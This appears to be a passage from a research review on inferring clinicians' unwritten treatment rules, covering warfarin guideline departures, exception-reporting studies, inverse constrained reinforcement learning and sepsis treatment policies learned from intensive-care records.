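They estimated it with a causal forest, a program that builds many decision trees. Each tree divides the trial patients into groups by characteristics such as age, weight and blood pressure, with splits intended to separate patients who benefit more from those who benefit less. The program then compares treated and untreated patients within each group and averages the results over all the trees.

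The estimated benefit for the veterans ranged from 4 percentage points at the 10th percentile to 10 points at the 90th. The CHADS2 score accounted for 67% of this variation. The rest came from other characteristics, such as body weight, smoking and haemoglobin level.

Hidden knowledge might appear in this remaining variation. Two patients may both score 3, but if one has much less to gain from warfarin, a physician has good reason to withhold it from that patient. Physicians hardly responded to these differences, but they responded much more strongly to benefit that the score predicted. Before they first mentioned the score, they were about 4 percentage points more likely to treat a patient for each additional percentage point of predicted benefit. Afterwards, they were about twice as responsive.

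Physicians treated 49.8% of the patients and prevented 49.8% of the strokes that treating everyone would have prevented, so they would have done equally well by choosing patients at random. The researchers also calculated what would have happened if physicians had treated the same number of patients but chosen them by a strict rule.

| How physicians choose the patients | Preventable strokes prevented | Strokes prevented per 10,000 patients in a year |
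|---|---|---|
| Their actual decisions | 49.8% | about 371 |
| Highest CHADS2 scores first | 59% | about 440 |
| Highest estimated benefit first | 62% | about 462 |

The treatment causes about 93 serious bleeds in all three cases, because the calculation assumes it adds the same bleeding risk for everyone. The strict rules therefore prevent 18% and 24% more strokes per bleed than the physicians did. Making every physician aware of the score but leaving the decision to them would improve this ratio by only 1%. Abaluck and colleagues lowered the two larger gains to 14% and 22% in their 2022 revision.

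### The assumptions behind the result

These gains depend on the trial results applying to the veterans. Abaluck and colleagues supported this assumption by showing that estimates from some of the trials predicted the benefit in the others. The veterans' average characteristics also fell within the range seen in the trials, and untreated veterans with a high predicted benefit had more strokes than other untreated veterans.

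The conclusion that departures are mostly mistakes also assumes that physicians do not act on useful information missing from the trial data. A physician might, for example, see that a patient is unsteady on her feet and likely to fall and bleed. The researchers checked this assumption in several ways. They used the veterans' records to calculate how likely physicians were to treat each kind of patient, and found that this likelihood did not help to predict who benefited in the trials. They also added records of dizziness, fractures, liver disease, alcohol abuse and other conditions that might make a physician cautious, but these explained little more of the physicians' decisions. The researchers acknowledge that this check reveals little about facts that no database contains.

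Physicians commonly say they withhold anticoagulants from old and frail patients because they fear bleeding. This fits the definition of an unwritten rule, but physicians may be badly wrong about the risk. Abaluck and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which physicians overestimated how often warfarin causes bleeding in the brain by a factor of more than 10. In another study, physicians changed their prescribing for other patients after one patient on an anticoagulant bled. The gain from strict rules also remained at 19% in a comparison of only patients with a similar risk of death, so caution about frail patients could not explain most of it.

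On this evidence, the rule looked like a shared error. However, the researchers' calculation gave every patient the same added bleeding risk of 1.9 percentage points, because the trials showed no reliable differences between patients. Patients could still differ in ways the trials did not detect.

### The 2025 version reaches a different conclusion

Abaluck, Agha and colleagues returned to this assumption in a February 2025 presentation, *Are Guidelines Worth Following?* They estimated each veteran's risk of bleeding without treatment, which averaged 5.0%, compared with 2.7% among untreated patients in the trials. Patients who stood to benefit most from an anticoagulant also tended to have the highest bleeding risk (a correlation of about 0.4).

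In a hypothetical group of 2,000 patients, half have high CHADS2 scores and half have low ones. Warfarin would prevent 6 strokes per 100 patients in the high-score group and 3 per 100 in the low-score group. Without warfarin, 8 per 100 patients in the high-score group and 2 per 100 in the low-score group would bleed. Warfarin adds 2 bleeds per 100 patients on average, but nobody knows whether it adds the same number in both groups or more among those who already bleed easily.

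| Who gets warfarin | Strokes prevented | Added bleeds if harm is equal for all | Added bleeds if harm is proportional to bleeding risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 patients with high scores | 60 | 20 | 32 |
| 1,000 patients with low scores | 30 | 20 | 8 |
| 1,000 patients at random | 45 | 20 | 20 |
| 1,600 patients at random | 72 | 32 | 32 |

If the harm is equal, doctors should clearly treat the patients with high scores. If it is proportional to bleeding risk, treating them prevents 60 strokes and causes 32 bleeds, while treating 1,600 patients at random prevents 72 strokes and causes the same number of bleeds. In that case, a doctor could do better than the guideline by withholding warfarin from high-score patients who bleed easily.

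Abaluck and colleagues found the same reversal in the veterans' data. None of the physicians in their simulation outperformed the CHADS2 score under the assumption of equal harm, but more than 90% did under the assumption of proportional harm. Under proportional harm, following the score strictly could be worse than treating at random. More than 90% of the physicians also outperformed the score when the researchers judged each approach by the worse of its two results.

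The trials cannot show which assumption is closer to the truth. Comparing trials with different bleeding rates, the researchers estimated that each additional percentage point of underlying risk adds 0.30 points of harm, but the standard error of 0.42 makes this compatible with either no relationship or a strong one. Evidence on cancer drugs makes equal harm less plausible. *Trials Avoid High Risk Patients and Underestimate Drug Harms* (Abaluck, Agha and Shah, 2025) compared patients at the 90th and 10th percentiles of risk. Serious side effects increased 2.5 times as much in the high-risk patients, who were a quarter as likely to enter a trial. The pattern may differ for anticoagulants, but their trials could also have missed high-risk patients.

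The new version therefore withdraws the firm conclusion that most departures are unjustified. It also gives a clearer example of a recoverable unwritten rule than the earlier version did. The guidelines built on the score gave no explicit instructions for calculating or using bleeding risk, but the physicians considered it anyway, and the researchers could detect this in the records. Whether the physicians gave it the right weight depends on harms that nobody has measured well.

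The presentation also describes a way to separate a shared rule from individual habit. If one physician gives anticoagulants to 70% of patients and another to 30%, they may still rank patients for treatment in a similar order. The researchers estimated how physicians rank patients within their own practice and then pooled the rankings. They conclude that following the pooled ranking is imperfect but may be better than following existing guidelines, although nobody has shown that it would improve patients' outcomes.

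### When colleagues review the reasons

Researchers can also ask other doctors to judge the reasons for a departure. Persell and colleagues did this in Chicago with 16 quality measures for heart disease, diabetes and preventive care. When a patient's treatment did not meet a measure, the physician could record a medical exception in the electronic health record. Global Family Doctor's summary of the study, *Medical exceptions to quality measures are usually justified* (2010), reports that physicians recorded 650 exceptions in seven months, 36 of them without any medical reason. Reviewers judged 93.6% of the other 614 appropriate, 3.1% inappropriate and 3.3% uncertain.

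More than half of the 614 exceptions concerned preventive services, and reviewers rejected only two of those. For heart disease and diabetes, the share judged appropriate works out to about 87%. A news report, Cardiovascular Business' *AIM*, adds that in 78 cases physicians made an exception because the patient did not have the diagnosis that had triggered the alert. These cases, 12% of all exceptions, were corrections to the data and offer no clinical rule to recover.

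This high approval rate does not contradict the first results from the veterans, because the two studies counted different things. A physician who forgets a drug or prescribes from habit has no exception to record. For example, out of 1,000 departures, physicians might record a reason for 100, and reviewers might approve 94 of them. The other 900 could all be mistakes. The Chicago reviewers also judged whether a reason was medically acceptable, which is easier than showing that the departure helped the patient.

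Payment could give physicians a motive to record more exceptions. *Implementation of EHR Based Strategies to Improve Outpatient CAD Care* (2012) describes four practices that added feedback and financial incentives to electronic reminders for coronary heart disease. Performance improved, but on three of the four measures this was because physicians recorded more exceptions, and prescribing did not increase. In what appears to be the same study, reviewers considered 87.3% of the exceptions appropriate, with those lacking a reason counted as inappropriate, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Physicians engage more with EHR prompts when feedback, incentives added*. The comparable 2010 figure is about 88% (575 of 650), so there is little sign that payment made the reasons worse. But the rise in exceptions could still mislead a program, like the extra diagnoses that followed Medicare's payment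 change.

Currie and MacLeod (2020), in *Understanding Doctor Decision Making*, used insurance claims from patients with depression to study whether skilled doctors make better departures from guidelines. Doctors often have to try several drugs to find one that suits the patient. Among skilled doctors, those who used a wider range of drugs had patients with better outcomes, except where their choices violated loose professional guidelines. Violations also predicted worse outcomes. Patients for whom standard treatment had already failed may have been more likely to get an unusual prescription, which would make violations look worse than they are.

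In this study, the useful knowledge was in how skilled doctors chose between treatments that the guidelines allowed. A program designed to find unwritten rules might therefore learn more from decisions that a guideline leaves open, such as when to add vasopressin, than from decisions that contradict it.

### Asking for a reason at the time

Three patients can have the same age, diagnoses and test results, and no warfarin prescription on record. One has fallen twice this month, one has refused the drug, and one gets it from another clinic. A program given only the doctors' actions would treat all three cases as the same decision to withhold warfarin. If each doctor had written down a reason at the time, the program could set aside the refusal, correct the missing prescription and look for other patients who fall often.

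In *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, Persell, Doctor and colleagues (2016) tested written justifications in a Chicago clinic with 28 clinicians. When a clinician in the justification group ordered an antibiotic for a respiratory infection, an alert summarised the guideline and asked for a reason. The reason became part of the patient's record, where colleagues could see it. If the clinician left it blank, the record would state that no justification was given. Clinicians who cancelled the order did not have to write anything. The alert did not appear for patients whose conditions, such as heart failure, exempted them from the guideline.

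For infections that do not call for antibiotics, prescribing fell from 22.2% to 4.7% of visits among clinicians who had to justify their orders. It also fell from 29.4% to 5.9% among clinicians who did not have to, so the requirement had no detectable effect. All the clinicians had taken a short course on the guidelines and knew that researchers were watching, which may explain the fall in both groups. The trial measured prescribing, not whether the clinicians' reasons were sound.

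Such a system may also collect few reasons. In the trial, the justification group wrote only 25 antibiotic prescriptions for these infections during the year. The alert could also change which departures occur, because a busy doctor may cancel a justified order to avoid typing, much as some may choose a ventilator setting that needs no explanation.

A Dutch trial had even more trouble collecting reasons. *Improving stroke prevention in patients with atrial fibrillation* (Arts, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2013) describes a plan to show general practitioners a message when a patient's treatment differed from the guideline. One group could dismiss the message only by giving a reason, which a committee would then check for validity. The researchers expected reasons such as patients' preferences, uncertain diagnoses and drugs prescribed by specialists.

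Arts, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2017) later reported in *Effectiveness and usage of a decision support system to improve stroke prevention* that the doctors opened only 5% of the 3,848 messages. Doctors in the group that had to give reasons declined the advice five times. In four cases, they gave an explanation unrelated to the guideline or said that the software had failed to detect the patient's warfarin. Only one explanation was a usable reason for departing from the guideline, which was too little data for the planned analysis.

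An alert that blocks the order until the doctor responds would collect more reasons but interrupt more work. Reviewing the reasons also takes time. In the Chicago study of exceptions, each review took less than five minutes, but it took 65 reviews, or up to about five hours of work, to produce one change in a patient's care. Reviewers looking for new rules could save time by skipping preventive services, where the study's reviewers approved almost every exception, and concentrating on reasons that recur but appear in no guideline.

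### When a departure is worth treating as a candidate rule

A high rate of departures from a guideline is weak evidence of an unwritten rule. Physicians who knew the CHADS2 score departed from it in more than 40% of cases, but even a long list of patient characteristics explained little of their decisions. A candidate rule should predict for which patients doctors will depart from the guideline, including patients whose records the program did not use to find the rule. The pattern should also appear within the practices of many doctors who know the guideline, because one doctor's consistent choice may be a habit.

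Before looking for a clinical reason for a departure, researchers need to confirm that the guideline applied and that the departure occurred. Diagnosis codes alone are not enough to show that a guideline applied. When Abaluck and colleagues checked charts at one veterans' hospital, 40% of the patients coded as having a current stroke had only a past one. Researchers should also look for the treatment in other clinics' records and exclude patients who refused it.

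The departure must also have a reason that concerns the patient's own condition, preferably one that several doctors recorded independently at the time. Avoiding warfarin because the patient bleeds easily qualifies, but avoiding it because a different patient bled last month does not, even if many doctors react that way. To detect such reactions, a program would need to link each decision to the doctor's recent experience with other patients.

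A clinical reason makes the departure worth testing, but a rule inferred from it may still be wrong. If the woman with pneumonia already has too much fluid, her doctor has a plausible reason to give less. However, the sepsis guideline panel cites higher odds of death among patients who missed the fluid target. Confounding could explain that result, so researchers should keep the exception as a candidate rule and record the evidence against it. An agent could point out the signs of excess fluid to the doctor without recommending a smaller volume.

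A rule can give bad advice by putting too much weight on a relevant factor. A later version of the stroke score added vascular disease, which helps predict who benefits from an anticoagulant. But in calculations by Abaluck and colleagues, which assumed equal bleeding harm, strictly following the newer score prevented slightly fewer strokes than following the simpler one for the same number of bleeds. Even one point, the smallest the scoring system allowed, gave vascular disease too much weight.

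## Inferring forbidden actions from what clinicians avoid

When doctors never choose a treatment, the reason may be that it is dangerous or that another one works better. Software that only counts how often they choose it, like the alert systems in Pittsburgh, can't distinguish these reasons. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning comes closest to doing so. Researchers assume a reward, such as the patient's recovery, and calculate how often experts who cared only about that reward would choose each treatment. If real experts consistently avoid a treatment that those hypothetical experts would often choose, the program infers a constraint against it.

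*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with two bridges. A lion sits on the shorter one, but the simulator where a program learns its route doesn't include the lion. A program that only maximises reward takes the short bridge, while experts take the long one. The program can infer from their detour that the short bridge is forbidden, without learning why. Similarly, it might infer that doctors avoid a certain dose, even if no record gives the reason.

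### When an absence is evidence

Suppose doctors can choose between three treatments with rewards of 1, 2 and 3. The usual model of their behaviour, the maximum-entropy model, assumes that they prefer higher rewards but don't always choose the best option. The probability of each choice is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its reward.

| Treatment | Reward | *e* to the power of the reward | Probability if all are allowed | Probability if C is forbidden |
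|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.72 | 0.090 | 0.269 |
| B | 2 | 7.39 | 0.245 | 0.731 |
| C | 3 | 20.09 | 0.665 | 0 |

In 20 similar cases, the doctors never choose C. If C were allowed, the probability of this would be (1 − 0.665)²⁰, or about 3 in 10 billion. The records are therefore about 3 billion times as likely if C is forbidden as if it is allowed. This is strong evidence for a constraint, provided the rewards are right.

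If doctors would choose a treatment only 1% of the time, it would be absent from 20 cases with probability 0.99²⁰ = 0.82 even if nothing forbade it, so its absence is almost no evidence of a rule against it. That probability falls to 5% only after about 300 similar cases. A rule against a drug that doctors seldom need could therefore go unnoticed in the records of a whole unit.

### From single choices to whole stays

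Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied this reasoning to sequences of decisions. For a hospital patient, such a sequence, or trajectory, would contain every state and treatment during the stay. The probability of the recorded trajectories under a proposed constraint is

$$P(D \mid C) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)}\,\mathbb{1}^{C}(\tau_i)}{Z(C)}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\tau} e^{\beta R(\tau)}\,\mathbb{1}^{C}(\tau).$$

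Here *D* is the set of *N* recorded trajectories, τ₁ to τ_N, and *C* is the set of forbidden combinations of state and action. *R*(τ) is the total reward of a trajectory. β describes how closely experts follow the reward. At 0 they choose at random, and at very high values they always choose the best option. The example above uses β = 1. The indicator 𝟙ᶜ(τ) is 1 if a trajectory contains nothing forbidden and 0 otherwise. *Z*(*C*) is a sum over all the trajectories the constraint allows, and it makes their probabilities sum to 1.

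Because the reward is fixed, the program can make the records more likely only by reducing *Z*(*C*). It does this by forbidding high-reward trajectories that no expert took. In the example, forbidding C reduces *Z* from 30.19 to 10.11.

A single exception rules out a constraint. If one doctor had chosen C in one of the 20 cases, forbidding C would give that case a probability of zero, which would make the whole product zero. This is a serious problem for medical records. In the sepsis data that Fang and colleagues used, physicians nearly always kept the vasopressor dose to 0.75 μg/kg/min or less, but they occasionally exceeded it, so this formula could never produce that limit.

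The formula can also be solved trivially by forbidding everything that nobody did. In a hospital, that would rule out sensible treatments for kinds of patients who never happened to arrive. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one constraint at a time. Each time, they choose the one that removes the most behaviour the model predicts but the experts never showed, and they stop when the fit improves by less than a set threshold.

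In a test of the method, 16 volunteers walked across a room with an obstacle on the floor. The program divided the floor into one-foot squares and correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it also wrongly marked three squares as forbidden. In a simulated grid, it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so moves in that direction would have been rare even without the ban.

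To learn what the walkers wanted, Scobee and Sastry had first recorded people crossing the room without the obstacle. Hospitals rarely have equivalent records from before doctors adopted an unwritten rule.

### Learning a constraint by gradient

Listing every combination of state and action is possible for squares on a floor but not for drug doses and blood pressures, which can take any value. Anwar and colleagues instead train a neural network, ζ_θ(*s*, *a*), that gives each action *a* in state *s* a number between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). The symbol θ stands for the network's adjustable weights. The value for a whole trajectory, ζ_θ(τ), is the product of the values for its steps, and it replaces the indicator in the formula above. The program adjusts the weights by following the gradient

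$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \frac{g(\tau_1) + \dots + g(\tau_N)}{N} \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[g(\tau)\big], \qquad \text{where } g(\tau) = \nabla_\theta \log \zeta_\theta(\tau).$$

𝓛 is the average log-likelihood of the recorded trajectories. ∇_θ gives the change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest, so *g*(τ) is the change that most increases the network's value for a single trajectory τ. The policy π_θ favours high-reward trajectories that satisfy the constraint as the network currently represents it, and 𝔼 is the average over the policy's trajectories. The second term comes from differentiating log *Z*, and it is an average under π_θ because each trajectory contributes to *Z* in proportion to its probability under that policy.

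The first term makes the network more permissive by raising its values for what the doctors did, and the second makes it stricter by lowering its values for what the policy does. Suppose that in the 20 cases doctors chose A five times (25%) and B 15 times (75%). At first, the policy chooses A 9% of the time, B 24.5% and C 66.5%. The doctors choose A and B more often than the policy does, so the network's values for these rise, while its value for C falls. The researchers then retrain the policy, which now chooses C less often, and repeat the process. Once the network forbids C, the policy chooses A 27% of the time and B 73%, which is close to what the doctors did, so the two terms nearly cancel. An extra penalty for every value below 1 helps prevent the network from forbidding more than necessary.

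Anwar and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that had to stay out of a forbidden area. Their program and a comparison program that learned by imitation both learned to behave like the experts. The researchers then transferred the learned constraints to two other robots, one of them with two disabled legs. The imitation program's constraint kept these robots out of the forbidden area but also blocked so many harmless actions that they earned less reward than a robot with no constraint. Only the constraint from the new method allowed them to match the experts. A program can therefore reproduce experts' behavior without correctly identifying which actions they avoid.

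### How a wrong reward invents a constraint

The calculation assumes that the researchers know what the doctors wanted. Suppose the reward measures only how fast a treatment raises blood pressure, and C raises it fastest. But C also requires a nurse to adjust it every few minutes, and the ward is short of nurses. If this lowers C's value to the doctors from 3 to −2, they would choose it in only 1.3% of cases, and the probability of not seeing it in 20 cases would be 0.77, even though no rule forbids it.

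A program that assumes a reward of 3 still calculates that a constraint makes the records 3 billion times as likely. More data only raises this factor, to about 10 billion billion with 40 cases.

The method treats whatever clinicians avoid for reasons the reward doesn't explain as forbidden, so it can find constraints only when the reward leaves something out. It recovers a safety rule if the missing factor is a danger to the patient, but produces a false rule with the same confidence if the factor is staffing, cost, habit or the patient's wishes. Researchers can reduce this problem by adding such factors to the reward, but only if they know about them and the record contains them.

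### The Constraint Transformer

Anwar and colleagues' program learns by trial and error in a simulator, and they left learning from records alone to future work. Fang and colleagues tried this for hospital patients with the Constraint Transformer. They trained the sepsis version on 14,313 patients from MIMIC-III and checked it on 6,275. For each four-hour window, the state contains 48 measurements and patient characteristics, and the action is the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose. The reward is based on the SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure. It penalises scores above 6 and any increase in the score, but does not account for staffing or the patient's wishes.

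The researchers first needed examples of violations, since the records do not label any and nobody can try dangerous doses on patients. They trained a model to predict a physician's next treatment and the patient's next state and reward. Then they started the model from a real patient's first state, set a very high target for its total reward, and had it generate artificial stays of 10 steps each. They treated these stays as violations because they assumed that a model aiming for more reward than the experts earned is likely to break rules the experts follow.

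This assumption would also treat a real improvement in treatment as a violation. The artificial patients have flaws too. Most of their measurements were within a plausible range more than 99% of the time, but sex and readmission status were valid only 60–70% of the time. A network that learns to separate real stays from artificial ones might partly rely on these errors rather than on dangerous doses.

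The next step is to learn the cost of each stay. For this, Fang and colleagues use a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, because it can take account of everything that happened earlier in a sequence. The cost is

$$C(\tau) = \sum_{t} w_t\, c_t,$$

where *c*_t is the cost at step *t*, given the patient's history up to that point, and *w*_t is the weight of that step in the whole stay. Training raises the cost of the artificial stays and lowers the cost of the real ones. The history matters because a dose of 0.80 is a sudden change for a patient who was on 0.10 but a small one for a patient who was on 0.75. A network that considered only the current dose could not learn a limit on sudden change.

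Finally, the researchers train a treatment policy π that earns as much reward as possible without exceeding a cost limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le \kappa.$$

Here *r*_t is the reward at step *t*, γ is a discount slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight, and κ is the highest total cost allowed on average.

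### Lower doses in sepsis

Fang and colleagues compared the new policy with physicians and with DDPG, an earlier reinforcement-learning program that had no constraint.

| Vasopressor dose (μg/kg/min) | Physicians | DDPG | Policy with inferred constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.75 | 2.27% | 7.44% | 0% |
| Above 0.9 | 1.71% | 7.40% | 0% |
| Change of more than 0.75 | 2.45% | 21.00% | 0% |
| Change of more than 0.9 | 1.88% | 20.62% | 0% |

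The constrained policy never recommended more than 0.11. The paper presents this as an appropriate dose, but it is far below what some patients get in practice. Clinicians on the sepsis guideline panel typically add vasopressin when norepinephrine reaches about 0.3. If the woman with pneumonia needed that much to keep up her blood pressure, the policy would give her at most about a third of it.

The low doses also don't show that the program discovered a limit near 0.75. The researchers wrote a constraint by hand that penalised vasopressor doses above 1 and fluid volumes above 2,000 mL in four hours. The policy they trained with it never gave a vasopressor dose above 0.0011, which they considered too little to have any effect. So we can't infer where a constraint's limit lies from the doses of a policy trained with it.

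Another result is hard to reconcile with a maximum dose of 0.11. Fang and colleagues report a root-mean-square difference of 1.13 between the constrained policy's vasopressor doses and the physicians', compared with 0.32 for a policy of giving no vasopressor. If the constrained policy's doses stayed between 0 and 0.11, the difference could be at most 0.43. The two results may come from different scales or different versions of the policy. Off-policy evaluation doesn't settle which policy is best, since one method ranked the constrained policy first of ten and another ranked it last.

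The researchers also examined the inferred cost directly and found that it rose with the SOFA score and lactate, and when blood pressure or heart rate left the normal range. Patients with higher costs died more often, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the cost reflects the quality of treatment. But a high lactate is mainly a sign of illness, and a treatment rule has to restrict what doctors do, not how sick their patients are. A more informative test would keep a patient's history fixed, vary only the next dose, and check whether the cost rises sharply.

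### Ventilator settings

For patients on ventilators, the policy chooses among seven levels each of oxygen and of the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths. Its pressure choices were closer to the clinicians' than those of the other programs, with an error of 2.88 cmH₂O compared with 5.51 for the next best. For oxygen, it did about as well as the best of them. Its choices were often near the clinicians' but rarely the same, so it scored only 0.03 on F1, a measure of agreement with clinicians' choices that runs from 0 to 1, while an older program scored 0.28.

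The paper has no count of unsafe ventilator settings like the one for vasopressors. The ventilation experiments therefore test whether the policy resembles clinicians' practice, and a resemblance would be only weak evidence that the program recovered a rule.

### Does agreement with survivors show safety?

Fang and colleagues' main evidence that the constraint helps patients is a score they call ω. They pick equal numbers of patients who survived and patients who died, and calculate how far the policy's dose is from the dose each patient received. The score is the percentage of survivors among the half of the patients with the smallest differences, so a policy unrelated to survival would score about 50%.

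| Policy | Fluid | Vasopressor | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, no constraint | 50.95 | 51.45 | 51.15 |
| New policy model, no constraint | 56.50 | 62.45 | 58.90 |
| New policy model, hand-written constraint | 54.70 | 59.85 | 57.80 |
| New policy model, constraint written by GPT-4 | 52.45 | 60.15 | 56.35 |
| New policy model, inferred constraint | 57.15 | 65.20 | 60.00 |

The paper reports an improvement of 8.85 points over DDPG, from 51.15 to 60.00. But the new policy model scores 58.90 without any constraint, so it accounts for 7.75 of those points. Adding the inferred constraint raises the score by 1.10 points, which is less than the standard deviation of either result across repeated runs (1.34 and 1.49). The gain for vasopressors alone is larger, at 2.75 points. With a different policy model, the constraint written by GPT-4 outperformed the inferred one, 57.88 to 54.49.

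A higher score would not necessarily mean safer treatment either, because patients with milder illness need less of the drug and are more likely to survive. Suppose that 70 of 100 survivors and 30 of 100 patients who died received no vasopressor. A policy of never giving the drug exactly matches the treatment of the 100 patients who received none, 70 of whom survived. It therefore scores 70%, higher than any policy in the table, although it would withhold the drug from every patient in septic shock.

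The paper's results suggest this happens in practice. The policy with the hand-written constraint gave almost no vasopressor, yet it scored 59.85 for vasopressors, well above DDPG's 51.45. The score appears to reward low doses, and the policy with the inferred constraint also gives low doses. To separate safety from milder illness, researchers would at least have to compare survivors with equally sick patients who died.

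### Several constraints can fit the same records

Even with the right reward, the records may fit more than one constraint. Suppose patients over 80 with failing kidneys never get a certain drug, and the hospital has no records of otherwise similar patients with only one of these traits. The constraint could apply to everyone over 80, to everyone with failing kidneys, or only to patients with both, and all three would fit the records equally well.

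The standard solution, as *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, is to look for the smallest constraint that explains the experts' behaviour. This prevents the program from forbidding everything it has not seen, but the smallest constraint is not always the safest. Here, that constraint would apply only to patients with both characteristics. If clinicians actually avoid the drug because of the patients' kidneys, an agent could then recommend it to a 60-year-old whose kidneys are failing.

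Liu and colleagues' survey describes more cautious alternatives. One treats any behaviour outside the experts' range as unsafe. It does not require a known reward, but it could stop an agent from helping an unusual patient. Another estimates a probability for each possible constraint. This would suit the kidney example because an agent could tell the doctor that the records support a restriction but don't show whether age or kidney function is the reason. So far, researchers have tested this approach mainly on problems that, unlike hospital records, have a limited number of separate states.

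### When clinicians disagree

Hospital records combine the decisions of many doctors, who may want different things. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for inferring the constraints that experts share when their preferences differ. The method estimates which type of expert produced each trajectory, learns a separate reward for each type, and then looks for constraints that make all the trajectories together more likely, repeating these steps until the results stabilize.

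They tested the program on a small grid where one type of expert preferred grass, the other preferred rocks, and neither could enter water. The program correctly inferred from 10 routes by each type that water was forbidden. It also forbade some ordinary squares that neither type had reason to visit. The equivalent in a hospital would be forbidding a harmless treatment because no doctor there had needed to use it.

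On a grid of 25 squares, the program's error in identifying the forbidden squares was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods. Allowing for two types of expert contributed little to this improvement. In a separate comparison over 50 runs, the error was 0.0233 with two types and 0.0267 with one, a small difference given how much the results varied. Most of the improvement may come from learning the rewards instead of assuming them, but Liu and colleagues warn that learning rewards and constraints together makes it even harder to tell which combination is correct.

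Shah and colleagues also have to set the number of expert types in advance, and their method finds only absolute prohibitions. If nine doctors in a unit never exceed a certain dose and a tenth sometimes does, the combined records contain violations, so the method can't recover the rule the nine follow.

Soft constraints are one way around this, because they limit violations on average instead of forbidding them. For example, an agent could be allowed to exceed 0.75 in up to 3% of decisions, which would accommodate the physicians' 2.27%. But physicians may have reserved those doses for patients dying of shock. An average limit does not specify which patients should get them, so an agent could stay within 3% and give the high doses to the wrong patients.

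### Moving a constraint to another hospital

Liu and colleagues use a choice between two routes to show why it matters whether experts avoid something because a constraint forbids it or because it carries a penalty that a large enough benefit could outweigh. The distinction also matters for treatments. Suppose that at one hospital treatment X has a reward of 10 and treatment Y has a reward of 9, but doctors always choose Y. The records fit both a rule that forbids X and a hidden disadvantage of X worth, say, 1.5 points.

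At a second hospital, Y works less well and has a reward of only 8. An agent that learned a constraint still chooses Y, while an agent that learned a penalty chooses X, which it values at 8.5. If X is dangerous, the agent that learned a penalty harms patients. If doctors at the first hospital avoided X only because it was inconvenient, the agent that learned a constraint withholds the better treatment.

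Records from the second hospital could show which explanation is right, provided its doctors treat similar patients and know the same rule. Fang and colleagues could not make this comparison with MIMIC-III alone. Liu and colleagues report that researchers have mostly tested the transfer of constraints in simulations, and that learning constraints from records alone still gives unstable results. These results depend heavily on the program's settings and on the mix of good and bad decisions in the data.

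### No inferred constraint confirmed by clinicians

None of these studies reports that clinicians have confirmed an inferred constraint as a rule they follow. Fang and colleagues compared their cost function with vital signs and mortality but do not report asking doctors about it. Shah and colleagues leave health care to future work. They give the example of cancer treatment, where patients share limits on toxicity but differ in how much they would endure to live longer.

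Doctors would also have difficulty judging the Constraint Transformer's output, because it is a number for each stay and not a statement they could accept or reject. Researchers would first have to turn the number into a statement, for example by raising the next norepinephrine dose in the record of the woman with pneumonia in steps from 0.1 to 1.0 and noting where the number rises sharply. Intensive-care doctors could then say whether they recognise a limit at that dose and whether it depends on her history.

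In the grid and robot experiments, the researchers set the constraints themselves, so they could check the answers. Hospital studies lack this advantage, but a hospital could create a similar test with a rule it already knows, such as a maximum dose that its ordering software enforces. Researchers would withhold this limit from the program, then check whether the program finds it and how many false limits it reports.

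## Learning treatment rules from outcomes in sepsis and intensive care

Alert systems and constraint inference are used to explain what clinicians do, whereas offline reinforcement learning is used to find treatments that would have worked better. It treats past decisions as unplanned experiments and favours those that seem to have led to survival. The policy it learns may therefore contradict clinicians' rules, even when those rules are good.

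Such a contradiction is hard to interpret. Suppose a program recommends adding vasopressin while a patient's norepinephrine dose is low, which clinicians rarely do. Clinicians may be waiting too long, in which case the program has found an improvement, or they may have a reason to wait that isn't in the record. To determine which, researchers have to estimate how patients would have fared under a policy that nobody followed, and this estimate is the weakest part of the research.

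### How the AI Clinician learned its policy

The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They used 80% of 17,083 intensive-care admissions for sepsis in MIMIC-III to learn policies and the other 3,417 to choose between them. They ran the final test on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals.

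The researchers divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record, from around the onset of sepsis, into four-hour blocks with 48 variables each. A clustering program grouped blocks with similar values to form the 750 states. For each state and each of the 25 treatments, they counted how often patients moved next to each of the other states, survived or died.

These counts are enough to calculate the value of a treatment *a* in a state *s*:

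$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s') + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

*P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the share of patients in state *s* who moved to *s*′ after treatment *a*. *R*(*s*′) is +100 for survival, −100 for death and 0 for any other state. *V*(*s*′) is the value of continuing with the current policy from *s*′, and γ discounts later rewards. In a process called policy iteration, the program switches each state to the treatment with the highest *Q*, recalculates *V*, and repeats until no treatment changes.

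A simplified example shows how the result can go wrong. Suppose 160 patients in one state got a little fluid and 90% of them survived, so that treatment is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80. Six others got a large volume and a vasopressor, and all six survived. Their treatment appears to be worth 100, so the program recommends it. But if its true survival rate is also 90%, there is a 53% chance that all six would survive (0.9⁶). Excluding rare decisions reduces this risk. In 513 of the 750 states, the AI Clinician recommended a treatment that clinicians had chosen more than 5% of the time. In the other 237, the evidence came from a smaller share of patients.

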